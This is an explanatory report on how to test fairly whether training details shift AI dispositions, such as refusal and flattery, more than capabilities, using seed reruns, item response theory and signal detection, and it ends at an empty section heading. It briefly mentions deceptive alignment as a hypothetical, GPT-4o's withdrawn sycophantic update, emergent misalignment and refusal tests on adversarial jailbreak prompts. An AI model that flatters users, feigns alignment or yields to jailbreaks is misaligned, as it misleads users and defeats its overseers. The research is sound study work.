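# Designing a fair test of whether AI dispositions are more sensitive to training details than capabilities

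## The claim and what a fair comparison has to measure

A large language model is a neural network that generates text. Its behavior comes from training, a long series of small adjustments to the network's internal numbers (its weights). Two models with nearly the same training can still behave differently, and many people who work on AI believe that small details of training change what a model tends to do more than what it can do. A capability is something a model can do at full effort and with good prompting, such as solving algebra problems. A disposition, which many authors call a "propensity", is something a model tends to do when several behaviors are open to it, such as refusing a request or flattering the user. In this report, "trait" means either one.

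If dispositions are more sensitive to training details than capabilities are, two companies could train models in almost the same way and get models that are equally good at algebra but differ in honesty.

Evidence for the claim often looks something like this example, with invented figures. A chat model refuses 90 out of 100 harmful requests. After a researcher trains it a little further, on a few hundred examples of compliant answers, it refuses 30. Its score on a knowledge test, with 14,000 questions on fifty subjects, falls from 68% to 67%. The difference between these drops could reflect a real asymmetry, but it could also come from the choice of what to compare. The extra examples were all about complying with requests, and none was about chemistry or law. The knowledge score is also an average, so it would not have moved if the model had gained eight points in half of the subjects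 and lost eight in the other half.

### Some training vocabulary

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to continue text from an enormous collection of documents. *LLMs roleplay characters* gives the example of an unfinished moisturizer review. To continue it well, a model needs some picture of the reviewer, who is probably a woman with dry skin and a habit of reading skincare forums. So a pretrained model has already learned to imitate many kinds of people, and it has also learned many facts.

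Later stages narrow this down. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* describes the company's own sequence, in which a pretrained model goes through supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate good responses to prompts. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. Preference optimization is related to both. It uses pairs of responses in which a person or another model preferred one, and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other.

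A run is one complete execution of a training stage and produces one model. Chance enters a run through the random seed, the number that starts the random number generator. Depending on the stage, the seed can determine the network's initial weights, the data order (the sequence of training examples), and the responses the model tries out in reinforcement learning.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a way to fine-tune a model with relatively little compute. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. For a 4,096 by 4,096 table of weights, which holds about 16.8 million numbers, a rank-8 correction consists of two thin tables with 65,536 numbers in total, or 0.4% as many. This makes it practical to train dozens of variants of one model, which is important for testing the claim.

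A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring them. A judge is a model or rule that labels responses, for example as refusals, when there is no answer key.

### Why dispositions might vary more

A comment thread contains a compact statement of the theoretical case. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, advertised jobs in a post titled *New roles on my team*. The LessWrong user mesaoptimizer, an independent alignment researcher, replied with reasons for feeling that applying would be pointless. One was a disagreement with the team's leader. It seemed clear to mesaoptimizer that "capabilities generalize farther than alignment", where alignment means having the values the developers intended. Another commenter asked what that meant.

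The answer ran roughly as follows. All data come from one consistent world, so a learner can pick up arithmetic from a thousand different examples, none of them explicitly about arithmetic. Even false statements have causes in that world and so carry information about it. Human values, however, are complicated and somewhat arbitrary products of the brains that humans happened to evolve, and most data do not indicate what they are. Training therefore instills stand-ins that match the intended values on the training tasks but can differ from them elsewhere.

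The questioner replied that this could mean two things. The first was that skills keep working in a wider range of situations than honesty or niceness do, which the questioner did not think the answer had established. The second was that training on diverse tasks with human feedback produces general competence by default but not robust alignment, because capabilities are more "convergent". On this reading, many other properties about as simple as the intended values do just as well in training, while competence has few such alternatives. When the questioner asked whether this summary was accurate, mesaoptimizer wrote, "Yes, as far as I can tell." The convergence argument is therefore the questioner's wording of someone else's view. It is an argument from first principles, and neither the questioner nor mesaoptimizer offered an experiment.

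The thread also doesn't directly address the claim about training details, because it is about whether training instills the intended values, not whether two slightly different runs instill the same ones. If several sets of values fit the training data equally well, something other than the data must determine which set a model learns. Suppose the random seed determines it, and half of all runs yield a model that refuses 80% of borderline requests while the other half yield one that refuses 40%. The refusal rate then has a standard deviation of 20 points across runs. But a steady bias in the training process, such as a bias toward simpler solutions, might determine it instead. Every run would then end with the same values, which might be the wrong ones but would not be sensitive to training details.

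The argument also has exceptions on its own terms. The questioner limited the point about competence to diverse and challenging training environments, since in simple ones a model may memorize answers or learn shortcuts. A narrow skill learned from a few documents could therefore vary between runs as much as any disposition. Developers also train some dispositions directly with thousands of examples, such as refusing to explain how to build a bomb. Those examples leave little ambiguity about how a model should respond to a plain request for such instructions.

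### Path dependence and the case for the dataset

*Path dependence in ML inductive biases* uses the term path dependence for how strongly a model's behavior depends on the details of its training run. When path dependence is high, the internal structures that form early differ between runs and determine what can form later. The post describes a hypothetical network in which either of two features may appear first. One leads to corrigibility (roughly, accepting correction by humans) and the other to deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to have the intended values, so a small change early in training changes the final model. When path dependence is low, different runs produce similar models. Early differences may still appear, but a more powerful structure forms late in training and erases them.

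The post stays mostly agnostic about which picture is right, but it says in a parenthesis that alignment "seems likely" to be more sensitive than capabilities to changes in the training procedure. It gives no argument for this. It then raises the possibility that the two are closely coupled, so that a lab that copied a procedure and altered it would damage capabilities as well. In that case the asymmetry would be small, and a lab that had damaged its model's alignment would at least have poor test scores as a warning.

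One reader commented below the post that some machine learning training processes are probably path-dependent and others are not. The reader added that low path dependence is hard to establish, because one would have to show that two models are equivalent on practically all inputs. The reader also noted that different seeds often give quite different results in reinforcement learning papers. Those papers mostly measure how well a system performs a task, so this observation is about capabilities.

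James Betker drew a much more sweeping conclusion from experience. Writing as jbetker (2023), in *The “it” in AI models is the dataset*, after almost a year of training generative models at OpenAI, Betker was struck by how similar the runs were. In a passage that Willison (2024) reposted, Betker concluded that practically every model with enough weights and training time "converges to the same point", and that its behavior depends on the dataset and "nothing else". This is a practitioner's impression, and its implications depend on what counts as the same point. Two models can make the same next-word predictions almost everywhere and still treat a rude customer differently. Betker was also dismissing the influence of architecture, training settings and the optimizer (the rule that turns errors into adjustments of the weights), not of changes to the data. So even if Betker is right, a few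 hundred new examples might matter a lot.

Another OpenAI developer, who posts as Roon, has described nearly the reverse. According to The Decoder's *Why GPT-4o's "personality" can't be recreated*, Roon holds that a model's personality can shift with every training run, even on the same dataset, because steps such as reinforcement learning involve chance. Roon is in a position to notice such shifts, but this is testimony rather than measurement. It also includes no comparable figure for how much, say, mathematical skill changes between the same runs, so it cannot show that personality changes more.

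Betker and Roon could both be right. Every pretraining run sees the same text, but in reinforcement learning the model trains on its own responses, so two runs that start from identical prompts soon have different data. That would explain why personality changes from run to run, but the same explanation would apply to mathematical ability.

### Spread, shift and the ratio to estimate

Betker and Roon were both talking mainly about what happens when the data stay the same. A developer who edits the data or the reward faces a different question, so the claim about dispositions needs a separate version for each case. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* also lists variance across runs and sensitivity to small changes in the setup as distinct properties that might not occur together.

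Call any small, specified change to training a perturbation. Some perturbations are random, such as a new seed, and some are deliberate, such as an extra hundred examples of polite disagreement. Now take one trait $t$ and one run $r$, and let $\theta_{t,r}$ be the true score of the resulting model: the score it would get with unlimited prompts and unlimited responses. Let $g$ be the scale on which the researcher has chosen to express scores, for instance percentage points. The spread of the trait is its standard deviation across runs that differ only by chance:

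$$\sigma_t = \mathrm{SD}_r\,[\,g(\theta_{t,r})\,]$$

The shift is the average change that a deliberate perturbation causes:

$$\Delta_t = \mathrm{mean}_r\,[\,g(\theta_{t,r})\,]_{\text{changed}} - \mathrm{mean}_r\,[\,g(\theta_{t,r})\,]_{\text{unchanged}}$$

Sensitivity means the spread in the one case and the size of the shift in the other. The quantity to estimate is a ratio, with the average sensitivity of a set of dispositions ($D$) on top and that of a set of capabilities ($C$) below:

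$$R_{\text{spread}} = \frac{\mathrm{mean}_{D}\,\sigma_t}{\mathrm{mean}_{C}\,\sigma_t} \qquad\qquad R_{\text{shift}} = \frac{\mathrm{mean}_{D}\,|\Delta_t|}{\mathrm{mean}_{C}\,|\Delta_t|}$$

A ratio of 1 means no asymmetry, and the claim is that the ratio is well above 1. The ratio uses the absolute values of the shifts, because otherwise a rise in refusals would cancel a fall in flattery.

The two ratios can give completely different results. Here are invented true scores, in percent, for one disposition and one capability, each from five runs of the usual recipe and five runs of a recipe with some added examples of flattery.

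| Trait | Usual recipe | Changed recipe | Spread | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery rate | 19, 20, 20, 20, 21 | 49, 50, 50, 50, 51 | 0.7 | 30 |
| Algebra accuracy | 54, 57, 60, 63, 66 | 55, 58, 61, 64, 67 | 4.7 | 1 |

The shift ratio is 30, and the spread ratio is about 0.15. Someone who edited the recipe would conclude that dispositions are far more sensitive than capabilities, and someone who reran it unchanged would conclude the opposite, though neither would have made a mistake. The table also shows that one run of each recipe is not enough, because chance alone gives the difference between two single algebra scores a standard deviation of about 6.7 points (4.7 times the square root of 2), much larger than the one-point shift. The shifts should appear alongside their ratio, because small changes in such a small denominator change the ratio a lot. If the algebra shift had been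 half a point, the ratio would have been 60.

Most well-known examples of unstable model character involve shifts in disposition. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* explains why the company withdrew an update that had made its chatbot flatter people. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes models that kept mentioning goblins, and part of the fix was to remove a reward signal that favored such words. The most striking example is OpenAI's *Emergent misalignment*, in which training on incorrect answers in one narrow domain led to broadly unethical behavior. These cases show that dispositions can change a lot, sometimes in ways nobody intended. They are weak evidence that capabilities change less, because users notice when a chatbot flatters them or talks about goblins, but hardly anyone would notice if the same update had lowered its organic chemistry score by four points.

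A fair estimate of either ratio has to compare like with like. A comparison can fail to do this in five ways, and the refusal example at the beginning fails in all of them. First, it compares one disposition with the average of fifty capabilities. Second, the perturbation targeted refusals but none of the subjects on the knowledge test. Third, the refusal rate rests on 100 similar requests, which may all switch from refusal to compliance together, whereas the answers to thousands of unrelated questions change one at a time. Fourth, a refusal rate can fall to zero, but if the knowledge test offers four options per question, guessing still scores 25%, so the same 60-point drop could not have happened there. Fifth, the two measurements differ in precision. With 100 requests, a refusal rate of 30% has a standard error of 4.6 points from sampling noise, the variation that comes from testing a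 fixed model on a finite number of prompts and responses. For the 14,000 knowledge questions, the standard error is 0.4 points, so even if the model had not changed, a second test with fresh prompts would probably move the refusal rate more than the knowledge score.

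## Deciding what counts as one capability and one disposition

The refusal example at the beginning compared a single disposition with the average of fifty capabilities. An average can stay almost constant while the individual scores in it change a lot, so this comparison doesn't show that dispositions are less stable than capabilities. The researcher could have compared the refusals with a single narrow capability, such as solving two linear equations in two unknowns, and that might have moved by 60 points too. Or the researcher could have compared the knowledge score with caution about risky requests of every sort, and perhaps neither would have moved much. The ratios $R_{\text{spread}}$ and $R_{\text{shift}}$ mean little without a definition of what counts as one trait.

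### Two response curves

Item response theory, the statistical theory behind many school and aptitude tests, treats a capability as a position $\theta$ on a hidden scale. (This $\theta$ is not a percentage, unlike the true score $\theta_{t,r}$ above.) In the two-parameter logistic model, the probability of success on a test item is

$$P = \sigma(a(\theta - b)), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

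Here $b$ is the item's difficulty, the value of $\theta$ at which a model succeeds half the time, and $a$ sets how steeply the probability of success rises around that point. A higher $\theta$ always makes success more likely.

This curve doesn't suit dispositions, according to Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, because having too much of a disposition can cause failure just as having too little can. A reckless investor and a timid one both make bad choices. Their model therefore gives each item an interval from $b_l$ to $b_u$, and success is likely only if $\theta$ lies inside it:

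$$P = \frac{\sigma(a'(\theta - b_l))\;\sigma(a'(b_u - \theta))}{\sigma(a'r)^2}, \qquad r = \frac{b_u - b_l}{2}, \qquad a' = a + e^{1/r} - 1$$

The denominator makes the probability exactly 1 at the middle of the interval. The adjusted slope $a'$ is steeper for narrow intervals, which keeps the probability close to one half at both ends.

One of their items offers a choice between a red car that gets 19.2 miles per gallon, a blue one that gets 14.9 and a yellow one that gets 21.2. The yellow car is the right answer. The item's interval runs from −2 to +2 on a scale where positive numbers mean a preference for red and negative numbers mean a preference for blue. The table gives the chance of success on this item and on an invented algebra problem of difficulty 1, with $a = 1$ for both.

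| Position $\theta$ | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problem | 2% | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| Car choice | 17% | 54% | 90% | 100% | 90% | 54% | 17% |

A model that moves from −1 to +1 goes from 12% to 50% on the algebra problem. On the car item it scores 90% before and after, even though it has switched from mildly favoring blue to mildly favoring red. A researcher who recorded only the success rate on the car item would miss this switch. Detecting it requires recording which wrong option the model picks, or estimating $\theta$ from many items with different intervals. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues do the latter by maximum likelihood: they find the $\theta$ that makes the observed successes and failures most probable.

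If $b_u$ goes to infinity, so that no value of $\theta$ is too high, the second factor in the numerator becomes 1 and the formula reduces to the logistic curve. Capabilities are thus a special case of the same model. I take this to be more about how test items work than about how training works, since neither formula implies that training moves $\theta$ further for a disposition than for a capability.

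### Measuring dispositions with instructions

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tried their method on twelve models: GPT-4o, o1 and ten open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) from six families. They measured preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on subjects one knows nothing about. For each of these four dispositions, each model answered several hundred easy multiple-choice items, once without special instructions and once under each of seven system prompts (standing instructions that come before a user's message). The prompts asked for levels of the disposition from −3 to +3. At +2 on risk aversion, for example, the prompt told the model to take the safe option unless the gamble was overwhelmingly better.

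In 37 of the 48 combinations of model and disposition, the estimated level correlated with the requested level at 0.9 or more, but the results varied widely by disposition. All twelve models reached 0.9 for color preference, while only four did for introversion, where one Nemotron model's correlation was 0.12. A researcher who tested a single disposition could therefore reach very different conclusions about how easily dispositions change, depending on which one they picked.

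The estimates can also fail because a model's answers no longer determine a value. When the prompt asked o1 for extreme reluctance to answer, the fitted level was −13.68 with a standard error of 393, on a scale whose labeled levels stop at −3. A training experiment would have the same problem if a perturbation pushed a model beyond the range of its test items.

Knowing an item's demands on dispositions also helped slightly in predicting whether a model would get it right. Using six existing benchmarks, the researchers trained a classifier on item annotations and tested it on a benchmark not used in training. Adding disposition demands to capability demands raised the classifier's AUROC (the chance that it ranks a random success above a random failure) by 0.019. On new items from benchmarks it had been trained on, the gain was negligible.

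These results all concern prompting, and training may not have the same effects. A model that plays a gambler when prompted may be hard to train into one, or may be easy to train into one even if prompting fails. The experiments also did not try to steer any capability for comparison, but they do provide a measuring method that a fair test could use.

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends that method to 28 dispositions, from temporal discounting to narcissism. Each has a written rubric for levels −3 to +3 and between 48 and 420 items, for a total of 8,376. One language model wrote each item for a target interval, and another judged the item's interval without seeing the target. The two intervals matched exactly for 30.5% of the items, and both ends were within one level for 83.2%. Exact matches were much more common for cooperativeness (62%) than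 for psychopathy (6%). Because both models worked from the same rubrics, even perfect agreement would show only consistency. No model has yet been placed on the battery's scales, but the battery makes studying many dispositions, instead of two or three, much easier.

### Being able to and trying to

A researcher still has to decide which traits count as capabilities and which count as dispositions. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability as a measurable behavior whose average stays well above a baseline across similar questions and prompts. Reliable flattery is a disposition, but it would also meet that definition, so the definition can't be used to separate the two.

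Philosophers often analyze human ability in terms of what would happen if someone tried, so a person can swim if they would swim when they tried. The same analysis applies to models without assuming anything about minds. A model can do a task if its attempts reliably succeed under some prompt and setup. An output counts as an attempt if the best explanation for it is that the model was aiming at the task. Evaluators can test whether it was by changing the question. If a model is adding two numbers, its answer should change when one of the numbers changes and stay the same when only the wording changes. Success without that pattern may come from a memorized answer key.

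A capability score should therefore count only the questions the model attempts. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 chemistry questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and refuses 20. It succeeds on 75% of its attempts. Fine-tuning then makes it more cautious, and it answers 45 correctly, gets 15 wrong and refuses 40. Its score over all 100 questions falls by 15 points, but it still succeeds on 75% of its attempts, so only its disposition to refuse has changed.

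This correction can mislead if the model now refuses mainly the hard questions, because its success rate on the rest would rise even if its skill hadn't changed. It is safer to compare only the questions that both models attempted, or to find a prompt that gets both to attempt nearly all of them. If no prompt can get a model to attempt an insult, its attempts might still succeed if it made them, but it seems odd to call the model capable of insults. In an experiment, it makes sense to record this result as "not measured", because a zero would treat a missing attempt as a missing skill.

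The conditional account works best if a model's skill stays the same when its answer style changes. Researchers tested this by fine-tuning gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, on two tasks at once with a different answer style for each, and then asking for the opposite style. For example, the model might learn to answer a table-lookup puzzle in bold and questions about recent news in plain text. On these two tasks, accuracy hardly depended on whether the answer was bold or plain, or hedged or confident. But after learning to answer news questions with step-by-step reasoning, the model did increasingly badly when it had to answer immediately. On chess puzzles, even bold type and hedging made a substantial difference to accuracy.

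The chess result is hard to interpret because the model followed the requested style less and less as training went on, and because chess differs from the other tasks in more than difficulty. Still, it suggests testing each capability under several answer styles and taking the best score. If a fine-tune makes a model terser, its mathematics score may fall because it has stopped writing out its reasoning, and testing other styles would show whether the skill is still there.

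### Refusal and calibration

Refusal looks like a plain disposition until one asks how a model decides what to refuse. It has to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, which is a skill, and it also needs some threshold for acting on the difference. Signal detection theory separates the two. Let $H$ be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and $F$ the share of harmless ones, and let $z$ convert a share into standard deviations of a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Then

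$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

The discriminability $d'$ measures how well refusals track harm. The criterion $c$ measures reluctance to refuse.

A model that refuses 84% of harmful requests and 16% of harmless ones has a $d'$ of about 2 and a $c$ of 0. Suppose its refusals of harmful requests fall to 50%. If its refusals of harmless requests fall to 2%, $d'$ is still about 2 and only the threshold has moved. If its refusals of harmless requests rise to 50%, $d'$ is 0 and refusals no longer track harm. A benchmark with only harmful requests shows the same 34-point drop in both cases.

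Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied this to 13 models under eight kinds of system prompt. Of the variance that other factors did not explain, the kind of prompt explained 29% for the criterion and 8% for discriminability. Every model was more willing to refuse under prompts that emphasized refusing than under prompts that emphasized answering. These results fit the idea that thresholds move more easily than skills, at least under prompting. But by the same measure, differences between models explained 94% for the criterion and 91% for discriminability, so models with different training histories differed greatly in the skill as well. Those histories differ in far more than small details, and three of the models answered only about 30 requests each, so the results are weak evidence about sensitivity to a seed.

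Labeling requests only as harmful or harmless ignores how harmful each one is. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) handles graded evidence in a related problem, when a model should act, by plotting how often the model says yes against an evidence score. The slope of the curve corresponds to $d'$, and its crossing point corresponds to $c$. A refusal test could use the same method with requests ranked by harmfulness, counting the slope as a capability and the crossing point as a disposition.

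Calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy, can be split similarly. The ability to tell right answers from wrong ones is a capability, and the general level of confidence is closer to a disposition. Suppose two models each answer 60% of questions correctly. One reports 95% confidence whenever it is right and 85% whenever it is wrong, so it is badly overconfident, but its confidence identifies every error. The other always reports 60%, which is perfectly calibrated but useless for finding its errors. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes how to measure the capability by treating each confidence level as a possible threshold and computing the area under the resulting curve. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues in effect already use both parts, since their 18 capabilities include recognizing the limits of one's knowledge and their four dispositions include answering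 beyond those limits.

So a fair test should treat the parts of refusal and calibration as separate traits. If a trait can't be split, the researcher can compute the ratio twice, counting the trait first as a capability and then as a disposition, or leave it out.

### Rules for drawing the units

*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a capability as a stable pattern across a group of similar test items. A benchmark can mix very different items, and a model may fail a single item because of ambiguous wording or an error in extracting the answer, so neither a benchmark's name nor a single item defines a capability. The same reasoning applies to dispositions. Without a test for similarity, though, researchers will decide by taste which capabilities to combine and which dispositions to split.

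A workable test is whether scores on different items rise and fall together across models. If the runs that refuse more lock-picking requests also refuse more requests about hot-wiring cars, the two sets of items measure one trait. The need for power and power as a value, which the battery by Romero and colleagues measures separately, are good candidates for this test. The battery separates them because research on humans does, but Romero and colleagues note that nobody has shown that the distinction holds for AI systems. If the two scores move together, including both would count one trait twice in the average.

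The models for this check should be pilot runs that differ in the way the main experiment's runs will differ. Across models from different companies, nearly all capabilities correlate, because larger models tend to be better at everything, and algebra and French might look like one trait. Among twenty runs of the same recipe they could easily come apart. The correlations also need a correction for noise:

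$$r_{\text{true}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{k_1 k_2}}$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ are the shares of the variance in each set's scores that reflect real differences between runs. If both shares are one half, two sets of items that measure exactly the same trait will show a correlation of only about 0.5.

Next, breadth has to match. Averages over many loosely related items move less than their parts, so the comparison should pair rows like these:

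| Breadth | Capability | Disposition |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Solving two linear equations | Refusing lock-picking questions |
| Medium | School algebra | Refusing questions about property crime |
| Broad | Mathematics | Caution about risky requests in general |

Intuition is a poor guide to whether two rows are equally broad, but we can count the contexts each one covers. Romero and colleagues wrote the items for each disposition around ten contexts, such as financial advice and cybersecurity, so a capability compared with one of these dispositions should also span about ten. If the disposition's items then rise and fall together across runs while the capability's items vary independently, that is a finding about how the traits are organized and should be reported separately.

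Finally, the researcher should fix all definitions before seeing any results from the main experiment. If twenty narrow dispositions haven't changed, but each measured shift has a standard error of 5 points, the largest measured shift in either direction will typically be around 11 points. A researcher who sees the results first and then chooses that disposition as the natural unit will mistake noise for sensitivity. The researcher should also decide in advance whether each trait counts as a disposition or a capability. Otherwise, "overconfidence" could be classed as a disposition if it moved and as a failure of calibration skill if it didn't.

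### When the model learned the trait

Even well-matched units leave a confound. The capabilities that researchers test, such as algebra or knowledge of history, come largely from pretraining, while the dispositions they test, such as refusal and flattery, come largely from later stages. This division is very rough, since developers now also use reinforcement learning heavily for mathematics and programming. Algebra appears throughout the pretraining text, whereas a developer may teach a refusal policy with a few thousand examples near the end. If a small fine-tune disturbs refusals more than algebra, the reason might be that refusing is a disposition, or that the model learned it recently or from little data, in which case any skill learned that way would be just as fragile.

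An influential view holds that a model gets its knowledge in pretraining and that later training mainly changes how it responds. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six pretrained models with their later versions on judging whether a person or an AI wrote a given German text, a question that has a right answer. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal states could tell the texts apart well, but the models' own answers could not. Later training made those answers worse on average, lowering $d'$ by 0.34. In judging whether negated statements were true, however, later training repaired several pretrained models' poor answers.

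In a further experiment, Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labeled authorship judgments about news texts to otherwise identical fine-tuning data. The model's answers improved on newspaper and textbook passages but became inverted on chat messages, where it tended to call human messages AI-written and AI messages human-written. The information about the texts in its internal states changed little. Telling human from AI writing is a capability by any ordinary definition, and a small amount of late training improved it on some texts and worsened it on others. This counts against the idea that only dispositions are easy to change late in training. It also fits the view that what late training teaches, including how to express knowledge in an answer, is easier to change than the knowledge itself.

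The remedy is to add the missing combinations, which are capabilities the model learned late and dispositions it learned early. Here is one possible set, with invented numbers for how many points each score shifts after the same small fine-tune.

| | Learned in pretraining | Learned in fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | School algebra: 2 | A made-up lookup puzzle: 12 |
| Disposition | American or British spelling: 2 | Refusing borderline requests: 12 |

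The usual comparison, between refusals and algebra, gives a ratio of 6. But the ratio within each column is 1, so in this example the whole difference comes from when the model learned the trait. If the puzzle score had moved by only 2 points, the ratio in the fine-tuning column would have been 6, and recency could not have explained it.

Researchers can easily create late capabilities by teaching a model facts about events after its pretraining data end, or a puzzle with invented rules. One fine-tuning study, covered later in the discussion of common scales, includes controls of this kind. Early dispositions are harder to find. Candidates include spelling, a preference for metric units and the usual length of an answer, but later training may have changed any of them. Testing the pretrained model and each copy saved during later training would show when a trait appeared, provided the prompts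 also work on the pretrained model, which has only learned to continue text.

Harmless dispositions such as these also avoid a problem with refusals. Developers often train refusals with extra examples and try to break them, so refusals may be tougher or more brittle than most dispositions. A researcher can avoid the effects of that special treatment by teaching the model a harmless habit, such as ending each answer with a question, alongside the invented puzzle. Both should get the same number of examples, shuffled together in the same stage of training, and the researcher should check that the model has learned both about equally well before perturbing anything.

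## Repeating training with different random seeds

Measuring how much a trait varies across random seeds requires training the same recipe several times. Developers rarely do this with their largest models because each run is so expensive. Most of the evidence comes from small models and short fine-tunes, and hardly any of it covers both a disposition and an equally narrow capability in the same runs.

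### What a seed controls

In pretraining, the seed normally determines the network's initial weights and the order of the training text. It can also change the text slightly. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained small models with ten seeds per size. Their software shuffled the documents before packing them into fixed-length sequences, so runs with different seeds used the same documents but placed them next to different ones and split them at different points.

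Fine-tuning starts from existing weights, so the seed affects less than it does in training from scratch. If fine-tuning adjusts all the weights, the seed may determine only the order of the examples. LoRA instead trains two small matrices whose product is added to the existing weights, and the seed also sets the random starting values of one of them.

In reinforcement learning, the seed also affects the sampled responses that the model trains on. Suppose one run samples an elegant proof at step 10, and another samples nothing like it until step 50. Training then strengthens that method of proof in the first model for forty steps before the second model samples anything similar.

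### Why the same seed gives different models

Training runs with the same seed can still give different results. A graphics processor (GPU) adds long lists of numbers in parallel, and the order of the additions can vary from run to run. The order can change the total because the GPU rounds after each addition. For example, with three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because rounding removes each 0.4. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101 after rounding.

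Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how fast such differences grow. They started three pretraining runs of a one-billion-parameter model from identical weights, with the same seed and code. After one step, at least 93 of the 99 tables of weights differed between runs, by a few parts per million overall. After 100 steps the difference was about 2%. They also repeated a complete pretraining run of 69,369 steps. The repeat's final weights were 94% as far from the original's as the final weights of a run with a different seed were.

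Other experiments suggest that training is most sensitive to small changes at the beginning. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Altıntaş, Kwok and colleagues made two copies of a network, altered one slightly and trained both on the same data in the same order. Altering a single initial weight was enough to make the copies reach different solutions, in the sense that a network with weights partway between their final weights made clearly larger errors than either copy. This sensitivity dropped sharply within the first 2% of training. Halfway through, only very large alterations, about a tenth the size of the initial weights, still had this effect.

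Fine-tuning begins after that period, so hardware differences may matter less there, although Altıntaş and colleagues also found that more pretraining made language models less stable on some fine-tuning tasks. Hardware differences mattered little when Chang and colleagues fine-tuned twelve models a second time with the same seeds, changing only how the GPUs divided the work. No refusal rate on any of seven sets of prompts changed by more than 2.3 points.

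A pretraining run is one draw from a range of possible models, whatever its seed, so giving two recipes the same seed doesn't remove chance from the comparison.

### Splitting the spread by stage

Chance enters in pretraining and again in post-training (all the later stages together). To tell the two contributions apart, a researcher can pretrain several models on the same recipe and then post-train each of them several times. Statisticians call this a nested design. If the contributions are independent, their variances add up:

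$$\sigma_t^2 = \sigma_{\text{pre}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{post}}^2$$

Here are invented refusal rates, free of sampling noise, for three pretraining runs with two post-training runs each.

| Pretraining run | First post-training run | Second post-training run | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 44% | 42% |
| B | 46% | 50% | 48% |
| C | 49% | 53% | 51% |

The two models in a row differ only because of post-training. Two numbers that are 4 apart have a variance of 8, so $\sigma_{\text{post}}^2$ is 8. The three means have a variance of 21, which includes half of the post-training variance because each mean averages two models. Subtracting that half, which is 4, leaves 17 for $\sigma_{\text{pre}}^2$. The total variance is 25, so the spread is 5 points, and pretraining accounts for 68% of the variance.

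A researcher with a single pretrained model could have repeated only the post-training and would have found a spread of 2.8 points, the square root of 8. Repeating only that stage could badly distort a comparison with algebra. If models learn most of their algebra in pretraining, chance differences in algebra also arise mostly there, and the researcher would miss them. Both traits need to be tested in the same models, with the same stages repeated.

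### The 150-model study

Chang and colleagues used a nested design to study refusals. They took 75 pretrained models from DataDecide, a public collection that covers 25 data recipes with three pretraining seeds each. A data recipe is a source of text and the rules for filtering and mixing it. Each model had one billion parameters and had trained on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

The researchers then post-trained each model twice, producing 150 models. Post-training consisted of supervised fine-tuning on 866,138 examples, of which 110,800 were about safety, and preference optimization on 378,301 pairs of responses. The post-training seed changed only the order of the examples.

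The researchers tested the models on 3,212 adversarial prompts, which are harmful requests worded to get around refusals. Every model answered every prompt 20 times, for about 9.6 million responses in all. WildGuard, a language model built for content moderation, labeled each response as a refusal or not. This gave each model a profile of 3,212 refusal rates, one per prompt. The researchers then correlated the profiles of every pair of models, correcting for sampling noise.

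| What the two models have in common | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The pretraining run | 0.984 |
| Only the data recipe | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

In all 25 recipes, pairs from the same pretraining run correlated more strongly (at least 0.966) than pairs from different runs of the same recipe (at most 0.857). Using different recipes lowered the correlation only a little further, but all of these recipes consist largely of web text, and more unusual data might have made a bigger difference.

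Much of the 0.779 correlation is unremarkable, because nearly all the models refuse certain prompts and comply with certain others. For 1,212 of the prompts, which combine 300 requests with 91 standard framings, the researchers subtracted the average effect of each request and each framing. The remaining variation still correlated at 0.946 within a pretraining run, but only at 0.421 between two runs of the same recipe.

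The profiles are distinctive enough to identify which pretraining run a model came from. Given one model from each of the 75 pretraining runs, the researchers matched all 75 of the remaining models to the right run. With only 50 randomly chosen prompts, they matched 98% correctly on average.

For the overall refusal rate, by contrast, the data recipe accounted for 49% of the variance between models, the pretraining run for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%. The corresponding standard deviations were 3.5, 2.7 and 2.1 percentage points. A new pretraining run makes refusal more likely on some prompts and less likely on others, and much of this cancels out in an average over thousands of prompts.

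Differences in the pretraining run and post-training seed together produce a spread of 3.4 points among models trained with the same recipe. This spread can mislead anyone who compares two recipes using one model of each, and 23% of such comparisons gave the opposite order to the one found with all six models per recipe. Adding post-training runs only partly solves the problem. Four runs on one pretrained model leave a standard error of 2.9 points, compared with 2.4 for two pretrained models with one post-training run each.

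These percentages are rough. The 95% interval for the recipe's share runs from 12% to 70%. With a second judge, the recipe's share was 23% and the pretraining run's was 49%. On benign prompts, where a refusal is a mistake, the recipe's share was 12% and the pretraining run's was 72%. So the share of a disposition's variance that comes from each stage can differ even between two kinds of refusal in the same models.

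### Reruns from the same seed

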